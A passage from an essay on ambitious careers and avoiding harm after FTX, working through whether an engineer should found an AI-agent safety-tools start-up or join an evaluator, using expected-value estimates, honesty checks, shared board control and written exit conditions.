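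However, 80,000 Hours has not become more cautious about failure. It still thinks that underconfidence is usually the more common mistake among people who want to do good, and that it is better to aim slightly too high than too low once the downsides are limited. This seems the right way to revise the advice, because FTX gave people reason to worry about causing harm and breaking rules, not about disappointing results. 80,000 Hours also worries that cautious people, who need its warnings least, are the most likely to heed them.

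The main rule, to avoid career options that could do serious harm, is least useful for the choices where people need it most. As 80,000 Hours admits, the options that could do the most good are often also those that could do the most harm, and if careful people avoided them all, none would be left working on the hardest problems.

### An offer to found an AI safety start-up

An engineer who worries about AI might have to choose between founding a company and taking a job at an independent evaluator such as METR. Investors have offered her $20 million to start the company, which would build tools for catching dangerous behaviour in AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Donations wouldn't cover the costs, so she would have to sell the tools to businesses that make or use agents.

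She should begin with who bears the loss if things go wrong, and whether they agreed to it. The investors know that most start-ups fail, and employees can accept the risk too if she is honest with them about the odds. If nobody else could lose, a 10% chance of success would be no reason to refuse. But a customer might release a dangerous agent because her tools had passed it, or the tools might make agents easier to sell and so speed up the race. The people harmed would not have agreed to the risk. This doesn't rule out the company, since untested agents are dangerous as well, but she has to weigh possible harm as well as possible failure. If the investors also want her to train frontier models once the tools make money, she would be putting everyone at risk, and would need as strong a case as Anthropic's founders think they have. She can refuse to train the models and still build the tools.

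A founder should decline a plan that needs deception or lawbreaking, whatever good she expects it to do. She is more likely to tell investors she is building an ordinary software company while telling recruits that safety will always come before profit. She can check whether she is misleading either group by giving both the same written account of what she will do when safety and revenue conflict. If the investors then withdraw, the plan depended on misleading them. Later, an important customer may want a safety certificate before the tests are finished. She may not keep a general promise to be honest then, so she should write a rule now that nobody issues a certificate until the tests are complete.

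Next she can estimate the benefit, and then shrink it. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball thought they would turn professional, though only 2% did. Founders have no obvious reason to be better judges of their own prospects. Suppose she thinks the company would do good worth 50, while similar companies average 5, and her errors are typically three times as large as the real differences between such companies. The corrected value is

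0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5

The job at the evaluator is worth 6, an estimate she can make more reliably. Shrinking has removed about four fifths of the company's apparent value without changing her choice. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the company does harm worth 200:

9.5 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.5

The job is now slightly better. The chance of harm deserves most of her attention, because changing it by one percentage point matters as much as changing her original estimate by 20.

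Control of the board could therefore decide whether the company or the job is the better choice. Suppose the risk is 2% if she controls the board, and sharing control lowers it in line with the 88% gap in fraud. The risk is then 1.06% (2 ÷ 1.88), and the company is worth about 7.4, which is more than the job. This is only an illustration, because fraud is only one kind of harm and the gap may not be causal. But it suggests that she should be wary if eager investors offer her full control as a favour.

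She should also find out who else turned down the idea, and why. If other engineers thought the work was dull or the market too small, their reasons are relevant to her chances of success but not to the risk of harm. If several of them decided independently that AI companies would use the tools to release agents sooner, she should take that much more seriously and lower her estimate. Applying 80,000 Hours' rule strictly might block every project in AI safety, because a significant minority of informed people objects to almost any cooperation with the companies. For a company that sells tests, it seems enough to ask whether changing the plan, for example by refusing customers who won't publish their results, would meet the objection. The strict rule makes more sense for a company that trains frontier models, because a mistake could affect everyone.

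Before she takes the money, she should write down the conditions under which she would leave. Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic does not state his. She might leave if most of the revenue came from making agents more capable, or if a customer released a model that had failed her tests and still advertised her approval. Someone else, such as a director who owns no shares, should judge whether a condition has been met, because by then she will have staff, shares and a reputation to protect. The OpenAI board's defeat in 2023 suggests that a formal power to intervene isn't enough, so employees and investors should know the conditions when they join.

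An altruistic founder may need this outside check more than other founders do. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* points out that start-ups normally become more careful as they grow, partly because their founders have more of their own to lose. A founder who plans to give her wealth away may not feel that pressure, so a bet that looked sensible when the company was worth $5 million can look just as sensible at $5 billion.

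Finally, she should ask whether she could afford to leave. Savings, contacts at other employers and a habit of living on less than she earns would all make it easier. If her family depends on her salary, she might save for a year first, but that only affects when she starts. The company also needs to be able to close without hurting people who rely on it. She could hire slowly and keep enough cash to pay staff and finish customers' tests. If she can't afford that, staff and customers would share a risk they may not know about.

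Based on these numbers, she should found the company if the investors accept the written account, shared control and the conditions for closing. If they don't, she should take the evaluator's job. Her modest chance of success hardly affects the choice.

For many other ambitious careers, the same questions take only a few minutes. A scientist might spend ten years on a malaria vaccine that will probably fail. Her funders have accepted that risk, trial volunteers give informed consent, and if she fails she can probably find other research to do. She can compare the expected benefit with that of her other options. Somebody who founds a payroll company to donate the profits can be almost as bold, except that the company will hold the wages of its customers' employees for a few days each month. She should keep those wages in an account that neither she nor the company can spend from.
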